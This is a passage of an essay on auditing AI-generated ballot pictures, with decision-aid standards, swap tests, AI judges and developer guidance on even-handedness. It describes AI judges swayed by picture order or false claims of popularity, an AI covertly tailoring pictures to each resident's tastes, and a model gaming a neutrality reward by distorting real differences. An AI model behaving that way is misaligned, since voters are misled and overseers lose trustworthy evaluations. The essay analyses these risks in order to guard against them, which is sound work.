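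The standards therefore work best together. Giving each option equal inputs is a sensible way to start, and measuring the depictions' properties helps find mistakes, but only an experiment on people can show whether the remaining differences affect their choices.

### How medicine defines balance

Doctors and researchers have faced a similar problem with patient decision aids, which are leaflets, videos or websites that help patients choose between treatments. *Balancing the presentation of information and options in patient decision aids* (Abhyankar, Volk and colleagues, 2013), a review for the International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS), defines balance as presenting the relevant options completely and without bias, "in content and in format". A complete set can include doing nothing, which in the town means leaving the square as it is.

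*Providing Balanced Information about Options in Patient Decision Aids* (Martin, Andersen and colleagues, 2021) revised the definition to explicitly cover "text and visual information" about all relevant options, including their benefits, harms and procedures. The presentation should be objective, complete, transparent and informed by evidence. It should not favour any option, and it should help people attend to what is important. A picture of the square that drew everyone's eye to a fountain could fail on that last point even if the fountain were in the plan.

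Parts of the standards for patient decision aids resemble a requirement that pictures have equal properties. *Person-based co-design of a decision aid template*, which covers an aid for people with a genetic risk of cancer, quotes an IPDAS criterion that asks for the good and bad features of options "with equal detail", for example in similar fonts and order. Medicine also has cases like the car-free square. *Processes for evidence summarization for patient decision aids* notes that balance is hard to achieve when the evidence shows much more benefit than harm, or the reverse. Listing benefits and harms in columns of equal length would then mislead the patient.

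Abhyankar and colleagues found ten early studies of decision aids that reported a rating of balance from at least ten respondents, and all ten relied on the opinions of patients or users. The share who found the aid completely balanced ranged from 16% to 96%. It was at least 70% in the six studies of aids with a side-by-side display, and 48% and 57% in the two studies of aids that clearly had no such display. The aids and decisions differed, so the layout may not explain the gap. More importantly, people can rate a leaflet as balanced because they haven't noticed how it influences them, and residents could do the same with a pair of pictures.

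Martin and colleagues suggest testing new components for bias by experiment and assessing what patients and experts believe, from several perspectives. The latest version of the standards came out in June 2026. Volk, Lewis and colleagues (2026) report in *Updated International Patient Decision Aid Standards (IPDAS version 5.0)* that 202 participants from 26 countries, including patients, policymakers and researchers, helped agree on the criteria. Seven criteria are necessary for a tool to count as a decision aid, ten are essential to reduce biased decisions, and 54 might improve the tool's quality. A town could likewise separate the criteria every set of pictures must meet from those that are only desirable.

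### The swap test

A swap test exchanges the depiction styles of two options to separate the effect of style from that of substance. The office makes a polished and a plain version of each picture, with the same content, and randomly divides people into two groups. One group sees the car-free square polished and the parking plain, and the other sees the reverse. Everyone reads the same proposals and chooses an option.

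Suppose 58% of people choose the square when its picture is the polished one, and 46% choose it when the parking picture is. The proposals are the same in both groups, so the 12-point gap comes from style (or from chance, if the groups are small). The gap counts the effect of polish twice, because switching the polished picture removes the square's advantage and gives parking the same advantage. Half the gap, 6 points, is the style effect. The midpoint, 52%, estimates support for the square when style is balanced.

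This arithmetic assumes that polish helps both options equally, which may not be true. Polish could add 10 points to support for the square, where shade and the colour of the stone matter, and only 2 to support for the parking spaces, and the two groups would still report 58% and 46%. To check, the office needs two more groups, one that sees both options plain and one that sees both polished.

| What people see | Support for the square if polish helps each option by 6 points | Support if polish helps the square by 10 and parking by 2 |
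|---|---|---|
| Square polished, parking plain | 58% | 58% |
| Square plain, parking polished | 46% | 46% |
| Both plain | 52% | 48% |
| Both polished | 52% | 56% |

In the right-hand column, the square loses when both pictures are plain and wins when both are polished. The 52% is the average of these two results, and the experiment can't show which of them is fair. The council would have to decide how much of the colour and shade residents should see before they vote.

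A swap test also measures only the effect of what the office swaps. If both versions of the square show forty-year-old trees, the trees affect both groups equally, and the difference in votes doesn't reveal their effect. To measure it, the office has to draw a version with the trees at the height the nursery will deliver and compare the votes. Testing for a tilt against the present square requires a separate comparison, between a photograph of it on a grey morning and one on a fine afternoon.

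### How many people a test needs

The number of people needed in each group is roughly

*n* = 7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares that choose the square in the two groups. The factor 7.85 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting a real gap of that size (its power) and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is no gap (its significance level). For 58% against 46%, the formula gives about 270 people per group. For 52% against 48%, it gives about 2,450.

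The smaller gap means a style effect of only 2 points, but that is enough to change the winner of a vote that ended 51 to 49. Detecting it would take about 4,900 people, more than many small towns have. An audit of a single vote can therefore detect a large tilt but will usually miss a small one. If the audit finds no tilt, the office should publish how large a tilt the audit could easily have missed, rather than call the pictures neutral.

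Even a successful test gives only a rough estimate. With 270 people per group, the margin of error on the 12-point gap is about 8 points, so the style effect, which is half the gap, could be anywhere from about 2 to 10 points. The midpoint of 52% has a margin of about 4 points, so the test can't show which option would win with balanced pictures. Distinguishing 52% from an even split would take about 2,400 people per group.

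If everyone sees the same pictures, the vote can't show whether they are tilted, because there is no other result to compare it with. The office could test the pictures on people from other towns, though they don't know the square and might react differently. Or it could post one set of pictures to a random half of the voters and the swapped set to the other half, and mark the ballot papers by version but not by name. The total would then be close to the midpoint. With about 1,000 voters, comparing the two halves would reveal a style effect of about 4.5 points or more. However, neighbours would compare leaflets, which could shrink the difference, and some would reasonably object to the council experimenting on them in a binding vote.

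### Why text alone is not a neutral baseline

A swap test compares one set of pictures with another, so it doesn't show what residents would choose if they knew the finished places. Using people who read only the written proposals as the baseline doesn't show this either. If 45% of them choose the square and 55% of people who also see pictures do, the ten-point difference combines the effect of what people learned from the pictures with the effect of being swayed without learning anything.

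Text can also distort choices. People usually demand more money to give something up than they would pay to gain it. *Hypothetical bias in stated choice experiments* (2021), a review of survey experiments on choices, cites a 2009 study by Bateman and colleagues in which a virtual-reality format significantly narrowed this gap compared with a standard presentation. In the town, drivers would lose parking spaces and pedestrians would gain paving, so a ballot without pictures could exaggerate the loss. The study is a good reason not to assume that the standard format is accurate, but it doesn't prove that virtual reality gave the right answer, and the review says that such formats need more testing.

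Visits to similar places would make a better baseline. The office could randomly choose some volunteers to spend one afternoon in a neighbouring town's car-free square and another in a rebuilt car park, while the rest see only the pictures. Both groups would then choose between the town's proposals. Wergles and Muhar made a similar comparison in Vienna between visitors to a finished square and people who saw visualisations of it, but they collected descriptions rather than votes.

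Whoever picks the places to visit can also introduce a tilt. Towns that regretted closing their squares to cars may have reopened them, which would leave mostly successes to visit. Residents from each side could agree on the list, and the visits should include at least one wet day.

Photographs taken after completion come too late for the vote, but they can show how inaccurate the renderings were. Downes and Lange couldn't always take theirs from the rendering's viewpoint, because later buildings had blocked some viewpoints. Their comparison was qualitative, and they distinguish it from studies that measure the size of a difference or ask people for judgements. A town could also do both, first by measuring tree heights in the rendering and the photograph. It could then show one new group the original pair of renderings and another group the same pair with the photograph in place of the winning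 option's rendering. If the weather in the photograph matched the weather in the rendering it replaced, a difference between the groups' choices would show how much the rendering's inaccuracy affected votes.

Only the winning proposal gets built, so nobody can compare a losing proposal's picture with a finished project. But a planning authority with twenty finished projects could compare them with their renderings and learn, for example, that the renderings typically show trees at twice their real height. It could then correct the next set.

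### Counting objects and scoring streets

Software can check hundreds of pictures in an afternoon, whereas experiments on people are slow. The simplest checks measure brightness and the share of green, or count cars, people and trees. The evidence for these checks is fairly good. *Interpretable Multimodal Framework for Human-Centered Street Assessment* (2025) reports a score of 0.84 out of 1 for detecting physical features in 15,360 images, on a measure that penalises both missed objects and false detections. That is accurate enough to detect that one picture shows a crowd and the other an empty pavement, but a person should recount any objects the argument depends on.

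Perception scores predict how people would feel about a street. They come from models trained to approximate the judgements of people who compared pairs of street images for qualities such as safety, as *Do Vision-Language Models See Urban Scenes as People Do?* (2025) explains. A higher score for the car-free picture doesn't show tilt, since people may really find that square more pleasant. The scores are more useful for comparing pictures of the same proposal. If the office's chosen picture of the square scores higher than 95 of 100 others that the image model made from the same request, somebody probably picked it for its looks.

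The scores match people's views more closely in some studies than in others. In the 2025 street-assessment framework, an AI model's subjective ratings were reported to be 89.3% consistent with residents' scores. The framework averaged many people's ratings for each image and several answers from the model, which removes much of the variation among the people and among the model's answers.

Using a stricter measure, Mushkani (2026) found much lower agreement in *Benchmarks for Vision-Language Models in Urban Perception Should Be Reliability-Aware and Negotiated*. Twelve people from seven community organisations in Montréal labelled 100 street scenes on 30 points, from visible features to overall impression. Seven vision-language models, which take pictures and text and answer in words, labelled the same scenes. The models' agreement with the human majority ranged from 0.16 to 0.31, where 1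 is a perfect match. Most models did better on visible features than on appraisals, and they generally agreed more with people where people agreed with one another.

Half of Mushkani's scenes were photographs and half were photorealistic synthetic images, and every model agreed less with the human labellers on the synthetic ones. If an audit compares a photograph of the present square with AI pictures of the proposals, the models would therefore be less reliable on the proposals. These results are tentative because each scene had only one to three labellers and newer models have replaced the ones tested.

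### The biases of AI judges

The office could also show both pictures to a vision-language model and ask which one looks more favourable. Researchers and companies already use these AI judges to evaluate image models. The judges' best-documented weakness is that their answer can depend on which picture comes first.

Huang, Song and Chen (2026), in *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, tested five AI judges, including ones built on GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5, on edited photographs. Swapping the order of two pictures reversed up to 60.9% of a judge's verdicts. Repeating the same question reversed only 1.0% to 10.5%, so random variation can't explain the difference. The judges also gave higher ratings when the request included a made-up claim that most people liked the edit. A council would therefore bias its own audit if it told an AI judge that residents had welcomed the car-free picture.

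A small sticker covering at most 4% of the picture shifted ratings more than changes to the whole image's colour or brightness did. Extra colour saturation never clearly shifted ratings beyond the judges' ordinary variation. That is mildly reassuring, but Huang and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Hwang and colleagues in which visual manipulations inflated AI judges' scores for generated pictures.

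Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Read-out*, also found a bias towards colour when they asked five vision-language models whether photographs were of good or poor quality. All five gave more credit for colourfulness than people did, and less for sharpness. In one large set of photographs, colourfulness was unrelated to people's ratings. An office that relied on such a model could mistake a vivid picture of the square for a better-made one and conclude that the parking picture needs more work.

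Li and colleagues found that the models' internal states contained much better information about quality than their answers did, and they recovered much of that information by changing a tiny part of a model. In the two models where they varied the number of human ratings, about 100 ratings gave 61% and 74% of the full improvement. So a town might be able to calibrate a judge with a modest number of local ratings. However, the correction had to be refitted for AI-generated images and did not carry over to yes-or-no questions.

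Larger judges can have less order bias. In *When the Judge Acts* (Seo, 2026), a small judge chose the best of three or four pictures for each of 300 requests. It picked the first picture 49% of the time, compared with 28% expected by chance, and changing the order changed its choice for 60% of the requests. When the request was for a picture of a Chilean family lunch, it chose whichever picture came first, so the average human rating of its choice was 0, 0.5 or 0.83 depending on the order. A larger judge had almost no order bias.

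Showing the pictures in both orders is the usual remedy. *DynT2I-Eval* (2026) counts opposite verdicts as a tie, and if one order gives a tie and the other a winner, the winner stands. A stricter rule that keeps only matching verdicts would leave fewer than 40% of the comparisons for the least stable judge in Huang and colleagues' study. Seo found that the value of such filters depends on the judge. For the small judge, choices that stayed the same after reordering were much better than random, but for the larger one the same filter mostly discarded good choices.

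Asking another AI for a second opinion may not help either. When Seo's small judge agreed with an even weaker one, its choices were worse than random, probably because both tended to pick early pictures. An office could mistake their agreement for independent confirmation.

Some judges barely use the picture. *MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) had 26 models score written answers to questions about images, then replaced the image with a black rectangle. A good judge should lower its score sharply. Gemini 3 Pro's scores fell by 91% of the largest possible drop on average, but GPT-5.1's fell by only 19%. Both models have successors, so these figures are mainly a reason to run the same test on whatever judge the office uses, and to replace that judge if its scores barely fall.

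An AI judge may also give higher scores to output from its own model family. *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias* (Koyama, Wada and colleagues, 2026) reports this for image captions by 12 models, and *Play Favorites* (2025) found that GPT and Claude judges tended to score text from their own families higher. Neither paper tested pictures, but it would be prudent to use a judge from a different company than the image model.

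Finally, an AI judge that usually agrees with people can still be easy to sway. In Huang and colleagues' study, the judge that agreed most with people ranked only third for giving the same verdict in both orders. The office can use an AI judge to suggest which pictures people should examine, but shouldn't let it certify that a pair is fair.

### An audit plan for the town

Before any pictures are made, the office starts the audit by writing down each proposal and listing which details the proposal fixes (twelve trees), which have evidence behind them (how many spaces fill up) and which are left open (the weather). It also decides how large a style effect would make it redo the pictures. If it set this threshold after seeing the results, it could choose one that its favourite picture passes.

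Next the office sends the image model many requests, since one picture may be sunny by chance. It could write ten versions of the request for each proposal and make ten pictures from each version. If 60% of the car-free pictures and 40% of the parking pictures are sunny, about 95 pictures of each proposal are enough to detect the difference with the same power as above. Pictures are much cheaper than participants, so the town can study the model's output thoroughly even if it can afford only a small swap test.

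Each request should be paired with another that swaps the descriptive wording. If the first asks for "a lively car-free square" and "an area with forty parking spaces", the second asks for "a car-free area" and "a lively square with forty parking spaces". Researchers test language models for political bias in a similar way, with matching requests about opposing sides. If the car-free option is shown with a crowd under both wordings and the parking option under neither, the difference comes from the model rather than the word "lively". The office would then check whether evidence about the two proposals justifies that difference.

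Raters nominated by the shopkeepers and by the square's supporters then examine the pictures the office wants to use. None of them works for the office. Each rater separately marks every detail that seems to help or hurt an option, and the office corrects it or explains why it belongs. Raters may complain about harmless details for tactical reasons, so they should have to point to the written proposal or the evidence. Both sides may also like the oversized trees and fail to mark them, so the panel needs someone with no stake, such as an arborist, and someone to speak for the weekend closure and for leaving the square alone.

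The raters should be free to answer that a pair favours neither option, and the office should report how many do. *The urban right to AI* describes a Montréal workshop in which 700 judgements favoured one model's images, 300 the other's and 1,100 neither. Leaving out the neutral answers would raise the first model's share from 33% to 70%.

After the corrections, the office runs a swap test on as many people as its budget allows. Before the vote, it publishes the photograph, every request and any automatic rewriting of it, the model's name and version, all the pictures including the rejected ones, the object counts, the raters' comments, and the test result with its margin of error. An opponent can then see whether the chosen picture of the square is typical of the hundred the model made.

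Few residents will look through 200 pictures, so the record also needs a summary. In a study with 291 Americans, Ding and colleagues found that their composite portraits conveyed an image model's biases as effectively as a table of data and took 32% less time to view. The office could make a similar composite for each proposal by taking the median colour at each point across its pictures. The pictures would line up well if they all started from the same photograph. Trees that appear in the same place in most pictures would show clearly, but a crowd would vanish if the people stood somewhere different each time, so the office needs to print a count of people beside the composite.

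## What an AI should do when asked to depict options, and how far it can be trained

An audit can find that an AI's pictures favour one option, but a small town may lack the money and staff to carry it out. It would be better if the AI drew fair pictures in the first place. How to do that depends on who is asking. An organiser, such as the planning office, wants pictures of every option for a ballot. A campaigner wants an appealing picture of one option. A resident wants to know what a plan would look like, perhaps before deciding whether to go to the meeting.

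### Three requests about one square

The three views of depictions lead to different advice for each request.

| Who asks | If realism helps people decide | If depictions need rules | If no depiction is neutral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Organiser | Draw every option as realistically as possible | Use the same viewpoint and conditions for every option, and keep a record | Draw several versions of each option, or only outlines |
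| Campaigner | Draw the option at its best, as long as the town could build it | Draw it at its best, but keep the measurements right and disclose the AI | Draw it at its best, and do the same for the other side |
| Resident | Draw the view from the resident's own front door | Draw the most likely result and list the guesses | Draw a good day and a bad day |

On all three views the AI may help the campaigner, which can seem odd because only the campaigner asks for a slanted picture. The experiments with labels and warnings suggest that people often don't allow for bias, so it is a weak defence to say that they can do so with a campaign leaflet. A better defence is that the shopkeepers can ask the same AI for an equally appealing picture of the parking proposal. This only works if the AI helps both sides equally well. It would be taking sides if it drew a charming square for one and a dull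 car park with a warning about exaggeration for the other.

There are no competing pictures to balance the organiser's, which go to every voter under the council's name. The office also asked for ballot pictures rather than an advertisement. If the AI makes the car-free square sunnier than the car park, it adds a bias that nobody chose and that the office may not notice.

Advocacy has limits too. The campaigner can set the picture on a June afternoon, since the town will look like that at times, but can't fairly show saplings as forty-year-old trees or add the council's logo. Similarly, a critic of the parking proposal can fairly show forty parked cars on a wet evening, but not eighty, because the proposal has only forty spaces.

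An AI that remembers earlier conversations could tilt its answer to the resident's seemingly harmless request in a way that is very hard to detect. If it knows that one resident cycles to work and another runs a delivery business, it could give each the picture they will probably like. Nobody else sees these pictures, so no opponent can point out what is missing. The AI should use what it knows about residents to choose a useful viewpoint, such as the route a wheelchair user takes to the pharmacy, but not to change the mood of the picture.

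### How to handle the organiser's request

The AI should start by asking about details that could change votes and that only the office can settle, such as how tall the trees will be on delivery, which year the pictures should show, and what else is on the ballot. It shouldn't ask about everything, because an officer who faces twenty questions will switch to a tool that asks none. It can choose sensible settings for the rest and state them.

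It is usually safest for the AI to keep the viewpoint, weather and time of day from the office's own photograph in every option, which leaves fewer choices for the AI to make and the office to defend. If the office wants different weather, the AI should change it in all the pictures, including the one of the present square. To keep the present square from looking worse than the proposals, the AI could apply the same finishing steps to the photograph, without changing its content, and return the original with it.

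The AI should include known drawbacks that would be visible. It should draw the number of cars expected from the parking counts, and if the car-free square will still get deliveries until eleven, a morning picture should include a van. But it shouldn't invent drawbacks to look balanced, because adding a puddle to one picture just to match the other misinforms people as much as adding an unplanned fountain.

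The AI should also mark what it made up. At the Montréal workshop where residents used an image model, Mushkani and colleagues told participants that the pictures were conceptual and non-binding. That is useful, but it doesn't help anyone work out whether a particular bench is in the plan. The AI could provide a second copy of each picture with every invented object tinted, and use the caption to name the two or three guesses most likely to matter.

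The AI can also offer a plainer style, such as line drawings of all the options, for people who find the realistic pictures too finished. The Montréal participants and experts suggested sliders for adjusting the pictures. A slider that changed the weather in every picture at once would let residents see each option in bad weather without letting anyone show only one option that way.

Sometimes a picture can't show the main difference between the options. If the town were choosing between free parking and a charge of two euros an hour, the pictures would be nearly identical, and the AI should suggest a table of costs instead. The weekend closure needs at least two pictures, one of Saturday and one of Monday. For the parking proposal, the time saved looking for a space has to go in the text, where it should be as prominent as the picture.

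Suppose an officer uploads a photograph taken on a grey morning and writes, "Please make pictures of our two proposals for the ballot leaflet." A good reply would begin with questions: "How tall will the trees be when you plant them? How many of the forty spaces do you expect to be full on an ordinary morning? And can people vote to keep the square as it is?" The officer answers that the trees will be five metres tall, about thirty spaces will be full, and people can vote for no change.

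The AI then returns three pictures with a note: "I kept the viewpoint and weather of your photograph in all three. I made up the people on the benches and the colour of the paving. The pictures can't show how long drivers will spend looking for a space, so I'd put that in the text. I can also make line drawings."

The officer finds the picture of the car-free square dreary and asks the AI to make it sunny. "I can add a second set that shows all three options in sunshine," the AI replies. "If only the car-free square is sunny, people may vote for it because of the weather. If you want a picture for a campaign leaflet instead, I can make just the sunny square." The officer takes both sets.

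The case is harder when an officer insists on one sunny picture for the ballot. Refusing would achieve little, since anyone can brighten a picture in ordinary photo software, and the officer may have a reason the AI doesn't know about. The AI could make the picture, say plainly that the set now favours the car-free square, and decline to write a caption calling the set impartial. Someone who thinks official ballots deserve stronger protection would want the AI to refuse. Refusing is reasonable if the officer is deliberately trying to deceive voters, but that reason doesn't apply to an officer who merely likes sunny pictures.

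### What developers have published about influence

Two large developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, have published general principles that support much of this conduct. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) describes how the company wants its models to behave. In the October 2025 version, OpenAI commits to not letting anyone use its models for targeted or large-scale manipulation, or for "eroding participation in civic processes". This is one of its "red lines", which Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found unchanged in the latest revision. A propaganda campaign with thousands of fake street scenes would probably cross it, but it is less clear whether one flattering picture on one town's ballot would.

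OpenAI published that revision on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values to use good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Model Spec now organises its guidance around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Supporting human agency means "strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and act for themselves", according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). For the town, that would favour showing residents what the AI guessed over giving them a prettier picture.

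OpenAI took a similar position in *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, which discusses an earlier version and says that models should avoid "steering users with an agenda". OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* explains that if the company trained models to choose which instructions to follow based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be deciding moral questions for a great many people. On this reasoning, even if an AI developer believes that towns should have fewer cars, its model shouldn't draw car parks badly.

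The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *OpenAI 更新 GPT 模型行為準則 聚焦五大核心價值提升 AI 倫理* that, under OpenAI's new guidance, models should be objective by default, but users can explicitly ask for a particular viewpoint. The campaigner can therefore still get help. The model shouldn't choose a viewpoint by guessing what the user prefers, which would rule out the flattering picture for the resident who cycles. 林 adds that OpenAI's models don't yet fully follow the guidance.

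It is hard to decide how far the AI should go when the officer wants something that isn't in the voters' interest. Mowshowitz quotes a passage in which OpenAI warns against a model that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants". The model should instead point out information and consequences the user may have overlooked, then let the user decide. The reply about the sunny picture follows this pattern. However, the user here is the officer, not the voters. OpenAI ranks the instructions of the company, the developer of an app, and the user, but doesn't include people in the voters' position. The model considers them only through other principles, such as care, which Newsroom America says includes "attending to the circumstances of those affected".

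Mowshowitz complains that many of the new Spec's examples have obvious answers and so teach the model little about difficult cases. A ballot picture is a difficult case because following the officer's wishes and strengthening the voters' ability to choose can require different pictures.

In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Anthropic says it wants its model Claude to use neutral terms where possible, represent several perspectives where people disagree about facts or morals, and generally avoid "unsolicited judgment or persuasion". It also wants Claude to give "the best case for most viewpoints" when asked, which covers a campaigner's request. But one character trait Anthropic has used in training is a commitment not to write rhetoric that could "be used for political ads or propaganda", which, taken literally, would rule out the campaigner's leaflet. Anthropic also tests Claude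 with requests for persuasive essays and counts refusals as a fault, so in practice it seems to want Claude to help each side argue openly.

Businesses that build products on Claude aren't bound by these standards and can configure it to reflect their own values, within Anthropic's usage policy. A firm that sells a picture tool to developers could set it up to favour new buildings, so a town that buys such a tool should ask what instructions it has been given.

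The 2025 Model Spec's definitions list images as one kind of content in a message and image generation as an example of a tool that a model can use, but they set no standard for a fair picture. The Spec does have a useful general rule: if a model can't carry out an instruction, it "should be explicit about this". An image tool that fails to draw a repaired street lamp should report the failure to the office instead of handing over a picture in which nothing has changed.

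### Training and testing even-handedness in text

Anthropic trains Claude to be even-handed partly through reinforcement learning, rewarding answers that better match a written list of traits. One trait is discussing politics so that nobody could identify the model as conservative or liberal. The company also gives Claude written instructions at the start of every conversation on its own site and found that these can make a substantial difference.

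To test the result, Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests from opposing sides of the same topic, such as one for an essay in favour of Democratic healthcare policy and one for an essay in favour of Republican healthcare policy. Another AI then checks whether the two answers are similar in depth, engagement and evidence, whether they mention opposing views, and whether the model refused either request. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly on even-handedness.

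In November 2025, Anthropic reported results for six models on 1,350 pairs of requests covering 150 topics. These are the scores for four of them.

| Model | Even-handed | Mentioned opposing views | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% | 46% | 5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% | 35% | 3% |
| Grok 4 | 96% | 34% | Almost never |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 66% | 31% | 9% |

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness and GPT-5 scored 89%. The developers have since released newer models, so the ranking matters less than the gap between the columns. A model can treat two sides alike and still leave the objections out of both answers. Pictures of a proposed square and a proposed car park could do the same by making both look attractive, showing the square's saplings as full-grown trees and leaving out the queue at the car park's entrance.

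Anthropic used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the grader, which could have favoured Claude models. When GPT-5 graded a sample, the two graders agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for people grading pairs in a similar test. But graders that agree can still make the same mistakes. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that GPT-5 sometimes rated a pair as even-handed even though one answer, while sounding helpful and neutral, hadn't done what the user asked.

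OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) used about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, with wording that ranged from emotionally charged liberal through neutral to emotionally charged conservative. An AI grader scored the answers from 0 to 1, with higher scores for more bias, and looked for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, giving political opinions as the model's own, covering one side more than the other, and refusing without a good reason.

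Bias was low for neutral and mildly slanted questions and moderate for charged ones. Strongly charged liberal questions had the largest effect. The GPT-5 models' bias scores were about 30% lower than those of earlier models, whose worst scores were 0.138 for o3 and 0.107 for GPT-4o. Training against these faults may not explain the whole improvement, since the models differed in many other ways. Even the sample answers that OpenAI wrote to illustrate objectivity didn't score zero.

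OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in ordinary use show signs of political bias. Most questions aren't political, which keeps this share down, and 0.01% of a billion responses is still 100,000. An AI developer's good overall score can't replace a check of the actual pictures used for a town's ballot, because the score is an average across all responses.

### Carrying the tests over to pictures

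OpenAI and Anthropic tested only text, but developers could adapt both methods to pictures. To adapt Anthropic's, they would ask the AI for a campaign picture of the car-free square and then for one of the parking proposal. The grader would check whether the AI drew both, whether both have the same level of finish, and whether both show known drawbacks. To adapt OpenAI's, they would describe the car-free proposal in five ways, from "an attack on local shops" to "a wonderful new heart for our town". The crowd and the light might reasonably change with the wording in a campaign picture, but they should stay the same in a ballot picture. The twelve trees should remain five metres tall in both kinds.

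Developers can do part of this test without generating pictures. Where a language model rewrites the request before an image model draws anything, they can compare the rewritten requests for the two proposals. If "cheerful" appears in only one, they have found a bias using a method that already works for text, and they can train the language model to avoid it. Balanced rewrites don't remove the image model's own habits, such as a tendency to add sunshine, so developers also need to test the finished pictures.

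Two essays can be equally thorough even if they differ in almost every word. Pictures are harder to compare, because two pictures from the same viewpoint differ in thousands of details, some of which the proposals require. Anthropic notes that the more dimensions a test of even-handedness includes, the less likely any model is to pass, but that a test with too few will miss subtle bias. Its example of an overly strict test is one that requires words like "although" to appear at the same point in both answers. Requiring the same number of shadows in both pictures would be a similar mistake. Developers would have to choose a short list of details that matter to voters, and campaigners on both sides would dispute the list.

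A blind spot much like the one Anthropic found in GPT-5 also occurs with pictures, because a neat picture that leaves out the requested change can look perfectly neutral. A picture test should therefore first check that each picture shows the proposal it is meant to depict, and compare the two only if both pass.

### Tuning an image model on Montréal residents' judgements

These evaluations measure whether a model treats sides alike. In *LIVS*, Mushkani, Nayak and colleagues (2025) instead trained an image model on what people in Montréal want from public space. They worked with 30 community organisations for two years. Workshop participants looked at pictures of existing public spaces and came up with 634 ideas about what makes such places inclusive. They and the researchers reduced these to six criteria: accessibility, safety, comfort, invitingness, inclusivity and diversity.

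The researchers then collected requests for pictures, 440 from workshop participants and about 2,910 from a language model, and generated pictures with Stable Diffusion XL. For each request they kept the four pictures that differed most. Eighteen people compared pairs of pictures, using a slider to show which one they preferred and how strongly, with neutral in the middle. Each comparison showed three of the six criteria because pilot participants had found all six too tiring. Cleaning the data left 35,510 comparisons for training.

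They used direct preference optimisation, or DPO, a form of preference tuning that needs no separate reward model. It relies on the fact that a tuned model already contains a score, because the standard formula for the ideal model links each picture's new probability to its score *r* and the penalty β. Solving that formula for the difference between the scores of two pictures *x* and *y* gives

*r*(*x*) − *r*(*y*) = β × [ln(new(*x*)/old(*x*)) − ln(new(*y*)/old(*y*))]

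where old and new are the probabilities of a picture before and after tuning. DPO puts this difference into the usual formula for how often people prefer *x* to *y*, then adjusts the image model until the choices people actually made are as probable as possible. For a diffusion model, developers have to approximate the probabilities from how well the model removes noise from each picture.

In a later workshop, residents compared pictures from the tuned and original models. They preferred the tuned model's pictures in 700 comparisons and the original's in 300, and were neutral in 1,100. (The conference paper gives a total of 2,200, but its counts add up to 2,100, which is also the total in *The urban right to AI*.) The tuned model did best on comfort and invitingness, which had more training data. People were neutral more often about inclusivity and diversity. The tuned pictures often had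 clearer walkways and better seating but didn't reliably include ramps, tactile paving or signs in several languages.

So local judgements can change what an image model draws, and most people who had a preference preferred the change. Two participants who joined after the workshops that set the criteria showed no clear preference for either model. With only two people, that could be chance, or the tuned model may have learned the taste of a group that had spent a long time discussing public space together. If a town tuned a model with one committee, the model might likewise reflect the committee's taste more than that of other residents.

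The neutral answers have several possible explanations. *The urban right to AI* finds more of them when the two pictures looked much alike or had poor image quality. But many people remained neutral about inclusivity and diversity even when the pictures were good and clearly different. Participants said that these qualities depend on subtle or symbolic cues that a picture may not show. The wording of the requests used to make the pictures also mattered, since people were neutral less often when workshop participants had written the requests than when the language model had. The dissertation recommends that a city treat frequent neutral answers about a quality as a reason to discuss it and to limit the use of pictures as evidence about it.

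The researchers left neutral comparisons out of the training because DPO needs a winner and a loser for every pair. Leaving them out can have a large effect. Suppose people make 2,100 comparisons between pictures that differ only in whether they include a bench. They prefer the bench in 700, prefer no bench in 300, and don't mind in the other 1,100, which is more than half. If each neutral answer counts as half a vote for each picture, the bench gets 60% of the votes and the picture with it should score about 0.39 points higher. If the neutral answers are dropped, the bench gets 70% and the gap is about 0.85 points. If half the model's pictures had a bench before tuning and β is 0.2, then 87% would have one afterwards with the neutral answers counted, and 99% with them dropped.

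DPO also needs a single preference for each pair of pictures, so the researchers combined the criteria by majority vote. If someone found one picture more comfortable and inviting but less accessible, the model learned that it was the better picture. In the town, such a picture could show a pleasant row of benches that leaves too little room for a wheelchair. *Pluralistic-Alignment Urbanism* (2026) treats this as a limit on what preference tuning can justify, because the training reduces several criteria to a single model even when residents helped choose the criteria.

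The larger problem for a ballot is that the model wasn't learning to match pictures to a written proposal. Participants judged which scene was more comfortable or inviting, and their definition of invitingness included greenery and open layouts. Tuning an image model on local taste may make it very good for a workshop on what to build, but it can also make the model worse at depicting a particular proposal. If the planning office used it for the vote, it might add greenery and seating to the parking proposal, or make the car-free square more generous than the plan.

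### Why neutrality is hard to train

Developers could try to train for fairness by rewarding an image model when two pictures look equally good. Let *a* and *b* be the appeal of the car-free picture and the parking picture on a ten-point scale. The reward could be −|*a* − *b*|, which is highest, at 0, when the scores match. Suppose accurate pictures would score 7 and 5 because people find the car-free square more pleasant. That pair gets a reward of −2. The model can get 0 by thinning out the trees in the square and adding flowerbeds to the car park until both score 6. This hides a real difference from the voters. The model could also get 0 by making both pictures so dull that nobody likes either.

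A better target would compare each picture with its own finished place:

reward = −|*a* − *A*| − |*b* − *B*|

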